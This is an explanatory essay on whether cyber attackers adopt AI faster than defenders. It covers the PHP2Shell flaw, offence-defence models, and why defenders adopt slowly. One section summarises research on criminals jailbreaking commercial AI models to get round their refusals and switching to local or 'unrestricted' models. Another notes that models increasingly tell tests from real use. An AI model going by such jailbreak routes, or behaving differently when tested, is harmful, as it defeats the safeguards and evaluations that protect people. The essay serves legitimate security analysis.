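# Can defenders adopt AI as fast as attackers? The transitional lead of cyber offence and what it gives a first mover

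## What does it mean for attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders?

Cyber offence means breaking into computer systems to steal, spy, extort or disrupt. Cyber defence means keeping attackers out, detecting them when they get in, and recovering afterwards. Both sides need to know where software is flawed, and AI systems have become good at finding these flaws. A language model that can spot a mistake in a large program can help a criminal exploit it or a programmer fix it.

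Many people who follow the field expect attackers to benefit from AI first. They think attackers will use a new capability almost at once, while old software, slow organisations and approval procedures will delay defenders. Attackers would then lead until the systems they attack catch up. Following one flaw through its whole life cycle helps show what would have to be true for this to happen.

### One flaw, from creation to repair

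A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do something its owner did not intend. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two related vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell.

Programmers nearly always create vulnerabilities without knowing it, so somebody has to notice them later. The PHP flaws had been in the code for decades, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the problem for two years, but did not see it as urgent and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found the flaws with the help of OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important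 lessons for IT leaders* says a human still decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a zero-day until the software's maker issues a fix. In this case, building the exploit was the hard part. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, quoted by Help Net Security, said that building it was at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve, and that frontier AI models had substantially lowered that barrier.

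The finder then has to report the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software maker privately and publishes only after a set period, commonly 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled such cases since 1988, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Richter (2026) reports in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* that the PHP researchers worked privately with the maintainers towards a release on 22 October. The details leaked about two days early. Amazon later found that someone had tried to attack one of its decoy servers on 17 October, but could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

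A patch changes software to remove a vulnerability, but it protects only the machines on which someone has installed it. PHP's small team (one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors) rushed the patch out on 21 October. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find the vulnerability it repairs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense? (2026)* cites earlier research in which disclosing a vulnerability and releasing a patch each made attacks more frequent in the short run. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it.

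A different and much larger group of people then has to install the patch. Linux distributors had received the PHP patch in advance, but customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for their provider. 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. For these, it offered at most a stripped-down fix that users had to build themselves. Many of these installations are legacy systems, old systems still in use that are hard to update, often because their maker, language or experts are gone.

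Three intervals in this story matter for any comparison of speed:

| Interval | Runs from | Runs to | Who has to act | The PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to patch | The maker learns of the flaw | The maker releases a fix | The software maker | About two months from the AI-assisted discovery, two years from the maintainers' first knowledge |
| Time to exploit | The flaw or its patch becomes public | The first known attack | Attackers | Minus four days |
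| Time to remediate | A fix is available | The organisation has installed it or otherwise removed the exposure | Every organisation that runs the software | Different for each machine, and for some probably never |

A negative time to exploit means that the attack came first. This is not rare among exploited vulnerabilities. About 23% of those recorded by the security company VulnCheck in the first half of 2026 showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But Google's threat researchers saw exploitation of only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities that became public in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

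A fix usually exists before the public learns of a flaw. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix came before disclosure in about 78% of cases and after it in about 8%. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that roughly 82% of flaws in Java packages had a fixed release available at disclosure. For 106 flaws that did not, projects relying on those packages had no fixed version to install for weeks to months.

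The public record is poor, though, especially on how quickly defenders act. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered dated evidence on 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them but found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%, and they could not find when the maker first learned of the flaw for any of them. Most of their exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the attack, which can be years after the attack itself. Public data do not show when individual organisations install a fix.

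### Being more capable and being quicker

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) trace the idea to military studies. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists other meanings: the temptation to start a conflict, the damage done, the leverage a threat gives, and inconvenience. He doubts that anyone could combine these into a single balance. Even the comparison of spending is hard to measure, because published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude.

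Arguments about the balance between offence and defence often confuse which side AI makes more capable with which side uses it sooner. These can be different sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs 100 and stopping it also costs 100. A new AI tool cuts the attacker's cost to 50 and the defender's to 25. Once both sides have the tool, attackers must spend twice as much as defenders, so it favours defence. But if attackers adopt it in January and defenders take another eighteen months, the same tool favours offence in the meantime, because an attack costs 50 and stopping it still costs 100.

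Those eighteen months are a transitional window, the period in which attackers can use a new AI capability and most targets are not yet hardened against it. Hardening is any change that makes a system harder to attack, from installing patches to replacing the system. AI developers can try to shorten the window through early defensive access, which lets vetted defenders use a powerful model before everyone else or with fewer restrictions. The window matters most to a first mover, meaning a state, company or group that can use a new offensive capability before its rivals can use it or defend against it.

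Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. Murphy and Stone say that later research mostly compared the benefits AI offers each side and did not ask how likely firms are to invest in getting them. What they call "leading-edge organizations", such as the largest technology companies, take cyber risk seriously and can change their defences quickly. Trailing-edge organisations have old software, few security staff and slow patching. An excellent defensive tool does not help a trailing-edge company until someone there buys it, installs it and acts on what it finds.

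### Does the attacker need only one success?

People who think offence has the advantage often say that the attacker needs to succeed once and the defender must succeed everywhere. The arithmetic is simple. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack on any one target works, and let the attacker try $n$ targets whose outcomes are independent of each other. All the attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

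$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With a 1% chance per target and 300 targets this is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Sixty-nine targets are enough for an even chance.

AI could raise $p$ by improving exploits, or $n$ by making labour cheaper. Murphy and Stone think $n$ has been the tighter limit, because there are far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. In their view, many badly defended firms have escaped because nobody got round to attacking them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly says that cyber operations are often limited by how fast people can work, and that capable enough AI could remove this limit.

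The 95% figure assumes, however, that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If all 300 targets run the same product with the same flaw, their outcomes may be linked. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one success drops back to 1%, but a success then compromises all 300. The average number of victims is three either way. The 95% is also the risk to the group as a whole. Each defender has a 99% chance of being fine, and only somebody responsible for the whole group, such as a government that wants no hospital to go offline, has to succeed everywhere.

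Lohn applies similar reasoning to the flaws within one target. A strong defensive AI agent might close a million weaknesses while a weaker offensive agent finds only a thousand. The attacker still has an opening if even one of those thousand is missing from the defender's million. If the defender has closed 99.9% of all weaknesses and the attacker's thousand are random draws, the chance of an opening is about 63%. But the draws may not be random. If the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one finds, the chance is zero.

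The standard reply to the saying is that an attacker who finds an opening has not yet succeeded, because an intrusion takes several steps. The attacker has to study the target, get in, gain wider permissions, move from machine to machine and then take or break something. A defender who detects one step may be able to stop the rest. If there are ten steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of evading detection at each, the intrusion succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The result is very sensitive to the chance of evasion at each step, rising to about 60% if that chance is 95% and falling to about 11% if it is 80%. Lohn's collection includes both arguments, listing "attackers only need one success" among the advantages of offence and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among those of defence.

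Some attacks require very few steps, such as those that used Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read other users' private information straight from a web server. Attackers can also try more than one target. If each attempt has an independent 35% chance of success, five attempts give about an 88% chance of at least one success. But a detected attempt may expose the attacker's methods and infrastructure, and defenders share what they learn, so the fifth target may be better prepared than the first.

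The aftermath of the PHP leak fits the reply better than the saying. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The number was low partly because the attack was harder to carry out on a live site than in a demonstration. The count is early, and more break-ins may come to light.

### Any victim, or one in particular

A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's data and demands payment, can target anyone who might pay. It can pick the hospital or school with the worst defences and abandon the ones that resist. For such an attacker, $n$ is in the hundreds or thousands, so the saying describes it well.

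In one of Lohn's examples, a military force needs the door locks of a specific building to open as its soldiers arrive. The attacker can try repeatedly, but the attempts are not independent, because each failure may alert the same defender. The defender can win just by delaying the attacker until the crisis is over. A spy who wants to stay inside one network for years has to break in again each time the defenders find and expel them.

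Some attackers fall between opportunists and those with a fixed target. An attacker who wants havoc in a particular city could go after the police, the fire service, the electric grid and a nearby dam at the same time, and would need only one of them to fail at the planned time. So cheap AI labour helps opportunists most directly, by letting them attack more targets. It helps an attacker with a fixed target mainly if it improves the odds at each step or shortens the campaign.

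### Forty-four effects

Lohn's study, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a broad attempt to work out how AI changes cyber conflict. He collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, added 48 propositions that other scholars had gathered about the character of cyber conflict, and asked how each would change as AI improved from fallible assistants to systems beyond the best human experts. Merging the repeats left 44 effects. Eleven concern the digital environment (more code to protect, for instance), ten the hardening of systems, eight the tactics of an engagement, four the incentives and opportunities of attackers, and eleven strategy in a crisis.

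Several of the 44 could favour either side. AI may write code that is more secure or less secure, and it may increase or reduce the flaws that many systems share. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour offence or defence, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals and AI affects them in opposing ways. He relied on a literature review and structured reasoning, without measurement, and he calls the individual assessments preliminary. His description of AI in early 2025 as often too unreliable to help inexperienced attackers much may be more out of date than the rest.

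According to the shorter policy brief that CSET published from the study, defenders could gain more from AI than attackers do, but this advantage is "far from guaranteed". AI would have to reliably do the hardening work that now overwhelms defenders, and defenders would have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and attack methods. They could then exploit their control over their own systems, where they can delay intruders.

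## Why do many expect attackers to lead only for a time?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) still expect such models to make software safer and defence to dominate in the long run, after a transition they call "fraught". Attackers could be ahead at first, particularly if AI companies release these models carelessly. Later, defenders should gain more, because they can use the models to remove flaws before new code ships.

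Anthropic sells the models in question, so it has an interest in this being true, but people outside the company hold the same view. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, think defence will probably win eventually, especially where software is easy to patch and check, as on phones, web browsers and major internet services. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, and they accept that a few years of constant hacks may come first.

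Six months earlier, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, had sketched how defenders might catch up, in four overlapping phases:

1. AI lets far more people search for vulnerabilities, and frees experts for harder problems.
2. Companies turn this research into a routine operation, which the authors call "VulnOps".
3. Software makers build discovery and repair into their production process, so that many flaws disappear before release.
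4. Organisations find and patch flaws in the products they run, without waiting for the vendor. The authors call this a self-healing network.

They label all of this speculation. The first phase helps attackers as much as defenders, since anyone can use the tools. Defenders pull ahead mainly in the third and fourth phases. Besides better AI, the fourth requires somebody to decide, for example, who is liable if a hospital patches a vendor's product itself and the product breaks.

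### What happened with fuzzing

Carlini and colleagues base part of their optimism on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. When researchers first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster. Attackers did, but defenders took up fuzzing too, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now use it to help secure important open-source software.

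Fuzzing never came close to finding every bug, though. Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that fuzzing takes a lot of work to set up, so fuzzers have barely tested many critical programs, and they can hardly reach network protocols. Attackers can look up which parts of a program OSS-Fuzz has missed and look for bugs there.

Even heavy fuzzing can miss a flaw for years. FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in it, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). FFmpeg splits each video frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the two uses never clash. An attacker who builds a frame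 with 65,536 slices can make them clash, and FFmpeg then writes data where it should not, though Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit. A random file is very unlikely to contain such a frame, but somebody reading the code can see that the numbers might collide. Language models search more like that reader. An account reposted in Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) describes a model studying past fixes to look for similar mistakes.

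If AI can search much more of the world's code than fuzzers could, defenders should eventually gain more from it than they did from fuzzing. But the transition may also be worse than it was with fuzzers, which left people to turn a crash into a working attack. Mythos Preview can often do this itself. Chauvin expects this ability to help mostly attackers, although defenders can use it to prove which reported flaws are serious. He notes that in 2025 about 4,000 vulnerabilities received a "critical" rating, while the US cyber agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of exploited ones. He thinks this gap exists mostly because attackers lacked time to exploit the rest.

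### Why more searching could help attackers first and defenders later

The best-known mathematical version of the argument predates these models. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more.

One of their examples is a land invasion. A defender with few troops has to leave parts of the border thinly held, and the attacker can mass troops at one of these weak points. Enlarging both armies at first allows bigger breakthroughs. But the border has a fixed length, so the weak points disappear once the defender has enough troops to hold all of it. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if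 both sides had had twice the resources.

In their model of cyberattacks, vulnerabilities take the place of points on the border. Attackers gain a zero-day when they find a flaw that defenders have not found. Let $N$ be the number of flaws, and measure the attackers' effort $A$ and the defenders' effort $D$ so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is

$$E[S]=\min\{N,A\}\cdot\frac{N-\min\{N,D\}}{N}.$$

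The number of flaws attackers can use depends on how many they find and what share of those defenders have missed. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. As both search more, defenders eventually have already found most of what attackers find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In this model, attackers gain first even if both sides get the same tools on the same day. This is a reason to expect a temporary lead that doesn't depend on defenders being slow, though slow defenders can add to it.

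The pattern does not hold everywhere. If a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles and each interceptor may miss, doubling the numbers on both sides doubles how many missiles get through. The defender could reverse this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible. Their prediction for software therefore holds only if defenders can find nearly all the flaws.

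### An illustrative calculation

It is easier to see how large these effects are with shares than with units of effort. Suppose attackers find a share $a$ of the flaws and defenders fix a share $d$. The number that stays usable is then

$$N\cdot a\cdot(1-d).$$

If both shares equal $p$, this becomes $N\cdot p\cdot(1-p)$. The table uses 100 invented flaws. Its last two columns add machines whose owners do not install the fixes.

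| Share each side finds ($p$) | Usable flaws, everyone installs fixes | Chance of at least one usable flaw | Average per machine, 80% install | Average per machine, 50% install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99% | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99% | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99% | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% | 20.6 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% | 20.1 | 50 |

In the second column, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 25 and then falls back to 9 as both sides' tools improve. The middle stage is worse if defenders adopt the tools later than attackers. If attackers move to 0.5 while defenders are still at 0.1, 45 flaws are usable. When defenders catch up, the number drops to 25, which is still almost three times the starting figure. In this example, defenders have to find 90% of all flaws to return to the old level of risk.

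Even then, an attacker who needs only one flaw will almost certainly have one. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, the average number of usable flaws falls to about one, but the chance of having at least one is still 63%. That chance falls to 10% only when each side finds 99.9%. So a criminal who wants a large supply of zero-days could run short long before an intelligence agency that needs a single good one.

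Garfinkel and Dafoe report an objection that Eric Rescorla made in 2005 to looking for flaws at all. He argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so defenders' searches hardly reduce the supply of flaws available to attackers. The low end of the table fits this argument, since defenders who have found 1% of the flaws have taken away only about 1% of what attackers find. The most sophisticated study of rediscovery that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of also supported Rescorla, though not conclusively. They respond that his argument holds at low levels of effort but fails at high ones.

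### When people do not install the fix

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops helping attackers as soon as defenders find it. This is too kind to defenders, as the PHP case showed. Let $s$ be the share of machines that install each fix. The average number of usable flaws per machine is then

$$N\cdot p\cdot(1-p\cdot s).$$

When $s$ is one half or less, this number never falls as $p$ rises, because better searching gives attackers at least as much on the unpatched machines as it takes away on the patched ones. At 80% installation, the average rises to a peak and then falls, but to no lower than 20, however good the tools become.

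Individual machines differ widely from these averages. If the same half of all machines skips every fix, the average of 50 in the last column means about 100 usable flaws on each of those machines and almost none on the rest. The trailing-edge organisations that Murphy and Stone describe would mostly be in the half that skips fixes.

The formula also understates the risk to unpatched machines, because it leaves out what attackers learn from published fixes. If every fix reveals the flaw it repairs, attackers can use any flaw that either side has found against a machine without the fixes. That is a share $p(2-p)$ of all flaws. At $p=0.5$, the machine has 75 usable flaws instead of 50. Defenders who search hard but install fixes slowly can therefore make some machines less safe than if they had searched less.

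When a maker removes a flaw before release, there is no fix to publish or install. That is why the optimists care so much about checking new code. Chauvin expects such checks to strengthen defence in the long run, but he expects a rough transition for software already in use, where fixes spread slowly and some devices cannot be patched.

### Do both sides find the same flaws, and equally many?

The table assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. Two sides with the same AI model may well find many of the same flaws, and a flaw that both find is one that defenders can fix. If $r$ is the correlation between their discoveries (0 if independent, 1 if identical), the number of usable flaws is

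$$N\cdot p\cdot(1-p)\cdot(1-r).$$

A correlation of 0.5 cuts the peak from 25 to 12.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that more correlation favours defence, so they call the short-run effect of automated discovery ambiguous. In principle, AI might help defenders from the start.

Chauvin thinks attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model would probably find mostly the same flaws. But attackers can concentrate on neglected programs instead, as they did with fuzzing, which makes the correlation between the two sides' finds lower or even negative. Similar tools are therefore likely to help defenders most with famous programs that everybody is checking.

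Equal shares are another simplification. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone who wants a flaw fixed as one defender, so a lone attacker has to find something that the maker, its customers and outside researchers have all missed. That could put $d$ well above $a$. But defenders must fix flaws as well as find them for those flaws to count towards $d$. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, is less confident about AI's ability to patch flaws than to find them, because a patch needs broader testing and understanding. If attackers find 90% and defenders fix only 50%, attackers can still use 45 of the 100 flaws.

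### Do the flaws run out?

The argument so far assumes a fixed stock of flaws. Security researchers have long debated whether vulnerabilities are sparse enough that fixing one makes a noticeable difference, or so dense that attackers can always find another.

Firefox is the most encouraging case for the first view. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 found with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 found with the later Mythos Preview. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also said that it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

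The jump from 22 to 271 does not show that few flaws remain, because the count would also rise if each stronger model found flaws that weaker ones missed. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues for this second explanation, claiming that earlier methods found few flaws because they searched only superficially. HackerOne runs a marketplace for finding vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in there being many. A better test would be to run a much stronger model on the repaired Firefox and see whether it finds fewer serious flaws.

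By contrast, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in cURL, a common tool for transferring data, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overstated?*. Sceptics took this as a sign that the model is weaker than advertised, but cURL may have had few flaws left to find. According to the same article, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a pattern more like Firefox's, and more data is needed to settle the matter.

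Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code people have reviewed with it. He reasons that nobody had searched most of this code before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone reading the right lines. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. But 20 to 30 of every 100 flaws would remain, and attackers who searched independently with an equally good tool could use 16 to 21 of those. That is below the peak of 25 but above the 9 at the start of the example.

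HackerOne adds that layered defences are weaker when flaws are common. Suppose an attacker has to get through five layers, each with a 50% chance of containing a usable flaw. There is a way through all five only about 3% of the time, but this rises to about 95% if the chance per layer is 99%. This calculation leaves out detection.

### New flaws and AI-written code

Programmers also keep adding flaws. Murphy and Stone note that new features, vendors' changes and even security fixes can introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave this out of their model, but they say defence wins decisively in the long run only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws and find them faster than new ones appear.

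As another invented example, suppose programmers add 20 flaws a year and defenders remove half of all those present each year. The total settles at 40, because defenders then remove 20 a year, as many as programmers add. Now suppose AI lets defenders remove 90% a year, but also lets companies write so much more code that they add 60 flaws a year. The total settles at about 67, which is worse than before. If the companies check their code before releasing it and let through only 2 flaws a year, the total settles at about 2.

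Schneier says that programs written by AI are currently full of vulnerabilities in general, partly because the models learned from insecure code and partly because many of their users do not understand security. He expects the models to improve, since tools that find flaws can also help train them to write safer code. He does not think anyone will produce code guaranteed to be free of vulnerabilities, but he can imagine code without any that are easy to find. Software that AI writes for a single user may also be harder to attack, because outsiders usually cannot get a copy to study.

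The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* is more pessimistic. It argues that a single big defensive effort will fail because offence keeps improving, so defenders will have to increase their investment just as quickly. But it ends with the hope that AI-driven defences will create a new equilibrium.

Some history supports the optimists. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) rejects the choice between calling software flaws sparse and calling them dense, because people who study flaws also learn to write better software. Around 2001, flaws in Windows were so easy to find that the US National Security Agency did not pay for them. By 2016, Windows was far more secure, and a flaw in an iPhone could sell for $1 million. The number of flaws may never reach zero, but finding a good one can become much more expensive, which is enough to move the balance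 towards defence.

### An advantage that does not depend on flaws running out

Attackers do not always need a software flaw. As flaws become scarcer, Schneier expects attackers to rely more on tricking people, stealing passwords and manipulating the defenders' own AI systems. Defenders would have to counter these attacks too to gain a lasting advantage.

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) that offence depends on creativity and deception, while defence depends on quick and accurate detection, which is what AI does best. Defenders are slow to adopt AI, partly because much of their work now consists of complying with rules, which gives attackers a short window. Once defenders do adopt it, he expects large and capable organisations to become harder to attack than they are now. Detection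 can catch intruders whether they got in with a stolen password or a zero-day.

Maschmeyer's main example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with help from its own AI agents. Maschmeyer thinks such a noisy approach is almost sure to alert the victim. But the agents still got in, and his claim that the company detected them "almost instantly" is hard to reconcile with four days of activity. His forecast also depends on AI remaining worse at deception than at detection. If attackers' agents learn to avoid detection, the defensive advantage he describes could shrink even after every defender has caught up.

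## Why might attackers take up AI sooner?

A criminal and a hospital can often subscribe to the same AI model on the day it is released. How soon each puts it to work depends on the steps they must take first, which are very different for the two.

### What a defender has to do first

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent that watches its network and disconnects any machine that looks infected. The hospital has to find the money, choose a supplier and agree a contract. Lawyers have to check whether patient data may pass through the supplier's servers, and engineers have to make sure the agent will not disconnect a working infusion pump. Staff have to learn to supervise the agent, and managers have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

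*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) gives some idea of how much work this involves. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, ran a commercially sponsored survey of 536 security and IT professionals. It found that 69% of their organisations checked outside suppliers specifically for AI risks, and 73% of practitioners said AI had changed what their team needed to learn. The hardest part had shifted from connecting AI to existing systems in 2025 to knowing whether to trust the output in 2026.

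Testing is difficult partly because there is no agreed way to do it. 54% of the respondents said there were no established frameworks for auditing AI, so each organisation has to devise its own checks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for ordinary software. They also found in February that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

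Many defenders skip some of these steps. In the SANS survey, 39% said their organisation used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy. Procedures therefore delay some uses much less than they would if everyone followed them. For example, an analyst can ask a chatbot to explain a log file without telling anyone, though using an agent that disconnects machines still requires permission.

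That permission is often limited. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports findings from the security start-up Strike48 that 47% of teams had humans carry out the agents' actions or approve them in advance. Only 30% gave agents high or full autonomy. The most common condition for trusting an agent, named by 57%, was accuracy proven over time in the organisation's own environment. A better model cannot much shorten the time needed to prove this, and an organisation that switches models may have to start collecting evidence again.

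### What an attacker has to do first

Attackers can adopt AI tools without going through a procurement department, and they can use many that other people have built. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) points out that most defensive AI tools also work for attackers.

But the major AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks, so a criminal has to find a way around these safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how this works in practice. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads from underground cybercrime forums, from November 2022 to December 2025, and closely analysed about 3,200 of them. They later added material up to July 2026.

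From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open models they could run on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because no company can update the model. These models were generally weaker and slower, and needed a lot of computing power. Others bought chatbots advertised as having no restrictions, but most reviews were poor. People claiming to have made one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

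Criminals using AI also hit their usage limits quickly and looked for cheap premium accounts, and by 2026 some sellers were taking payment for access that did not exist. Newcomers needed considerable expertise to get anything useful out of the models, and even experienced users hesitated to launch an AI-written attack without testing it for a long time. Using a company's chatbot also risks exposure, since the police could use it to watch what criminals are doing.

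Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make crime difficult and expensive enough to limit it on a large scale, even though determined people get around them. Safeguards matter less for the first use of a new model, because an attacker with a working jailbreak can start the same day, while a hospital is still waiting for its lawyers to approve the model.

### A failed attack and a wrong block

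Guo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the consequences of mistakes. An attacker can usually adjust a failed attack and run it again. A defender's AI may stop a hospital ward or a payment system if it blocks the wrong machine, or break the software it was meant to protect if it installs a faulty patch. It can also miss a real attack. Defenders therefore need a more reliable tool before they can use it unsupervised.

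A simple calculation shows how much more reliable. Let $q$ be the chance that an AI tool gets an action right. A defender gains $B$ from each correct block and loses $L$ from each wrong one, so automatic blocking pays only if

$$qB>(1-q)L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{L}{B+L}.$$

An attacker who spends $c$ on each attempt and gains $G$ from a success profits on average if the probability of success $q$ exceeds $c/G$. Suppose that a successful attack earns 100 times what an attempt costs, and that a wrong block costs the defender 99 times what a correct one saves. The attacker then needs a tool that works more than 1% of the time, while the defender needs one that is right more than 99% of the time. If AI improves gradually from 1% to 99%, attackers can use it throughout that period, before it is reliable enough for defenders.

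The defender's threshold is also harder to reach than it looks, because nearly all network activity is harmless. If a network has 10,000 events a day, ten of them malicious, a tool that correctly classifies 99% of each kind will flag about ten attacks and a hundred harmless events. If the tool automatically blocks everything it flags, about ten of every eleven blocks will be wrong. For 99% of its blocks to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

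Existing tools do make such mistakes. About two-thirds of the practitioners in the SANS survey said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Only 30% were confident in letting AI confirm threats without human review. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects and responds to threats rose from 45% to 63% in a year. One SANS instructor thinks this is because teams now use AI enough to notice its faults, not because the tools have got worse.

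Defenders can avoid many serious errors by having a person approve each action an AI agent takes, but they then lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive. In other work, mistakes do little harm. If a model reports a nonexistent flaw in a company's source code, the company loses only the time a programmer spends checking. Defenders have more to lose from errors than attackers do, but this should delay automatic blocking and patching much more than the search for flaws.

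Not every attacker can tolerate mistakes. CNAS argues that unreliable AI is most useful to attackers who are willing to accept collateral damage. A ransomware gang can keep operating even if most of its attacks fail, but a spy hidden in one ministry's network may lose all access through a single mistake, and so needs a reliable tool almost as much as a hospital defending its systems does.

### Who can afford the strongest models?

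CNAS also argues that the cost of computing power could favour attackers. Most automated security tools used to need little computing power, so a defender could run them everywhere. The most capable AI needs much more, particularly when it works on a problem for a long time. If this continues, defenders may be unable to afford the best models for everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford them for a few chosen targets.

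Suppose the hospital has 1,000 different programs and devices, and a thorough search of each costs $10,000. Searching them all would cost the hospital $10 million. An attacker could search just five for $50,000, and the hospital would not know which five.

However, the hospital does not have to pay for all of this itself. If 2,000 hospitals use the same infusion pump, its maker can search the pump's software once, at a cost of $5 per hospital. The CNAS argument is therefore weak for popular products, provided their makers do the searching. It is much stronger for software that only one organisation uses and for each organisation's own network setup, because nobody else will pay to check those. If prices fall, the hospital will eventually be able to afford today's best search for everything it owns, but by then attackers may have moved on to a newer and more expensive model.

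High costs most favour attackers with plenty of money and a few valuable targets, such as intelligence agencies. Guo and colleagues also expect well-resourced attackers to benefit first, because they can develop specialised models and agents. High costs would price out the forum users who were looking for cheap accounts, along with the smaller defenders.

### Companies that move early and criminals who don't

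Some defenders are better placed than nearly any attacker. A large technology company owns the code it has to protect, knows its own network, and can buy far more computing power than a criminal gang. When Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find flaws in Firefox, it could repair them without asking another company to act. Guo and colleagues accept that large organisations usually have much more computing power and expertise than individual attackers, but think that using these to fix fundamental weaknesses will take time.

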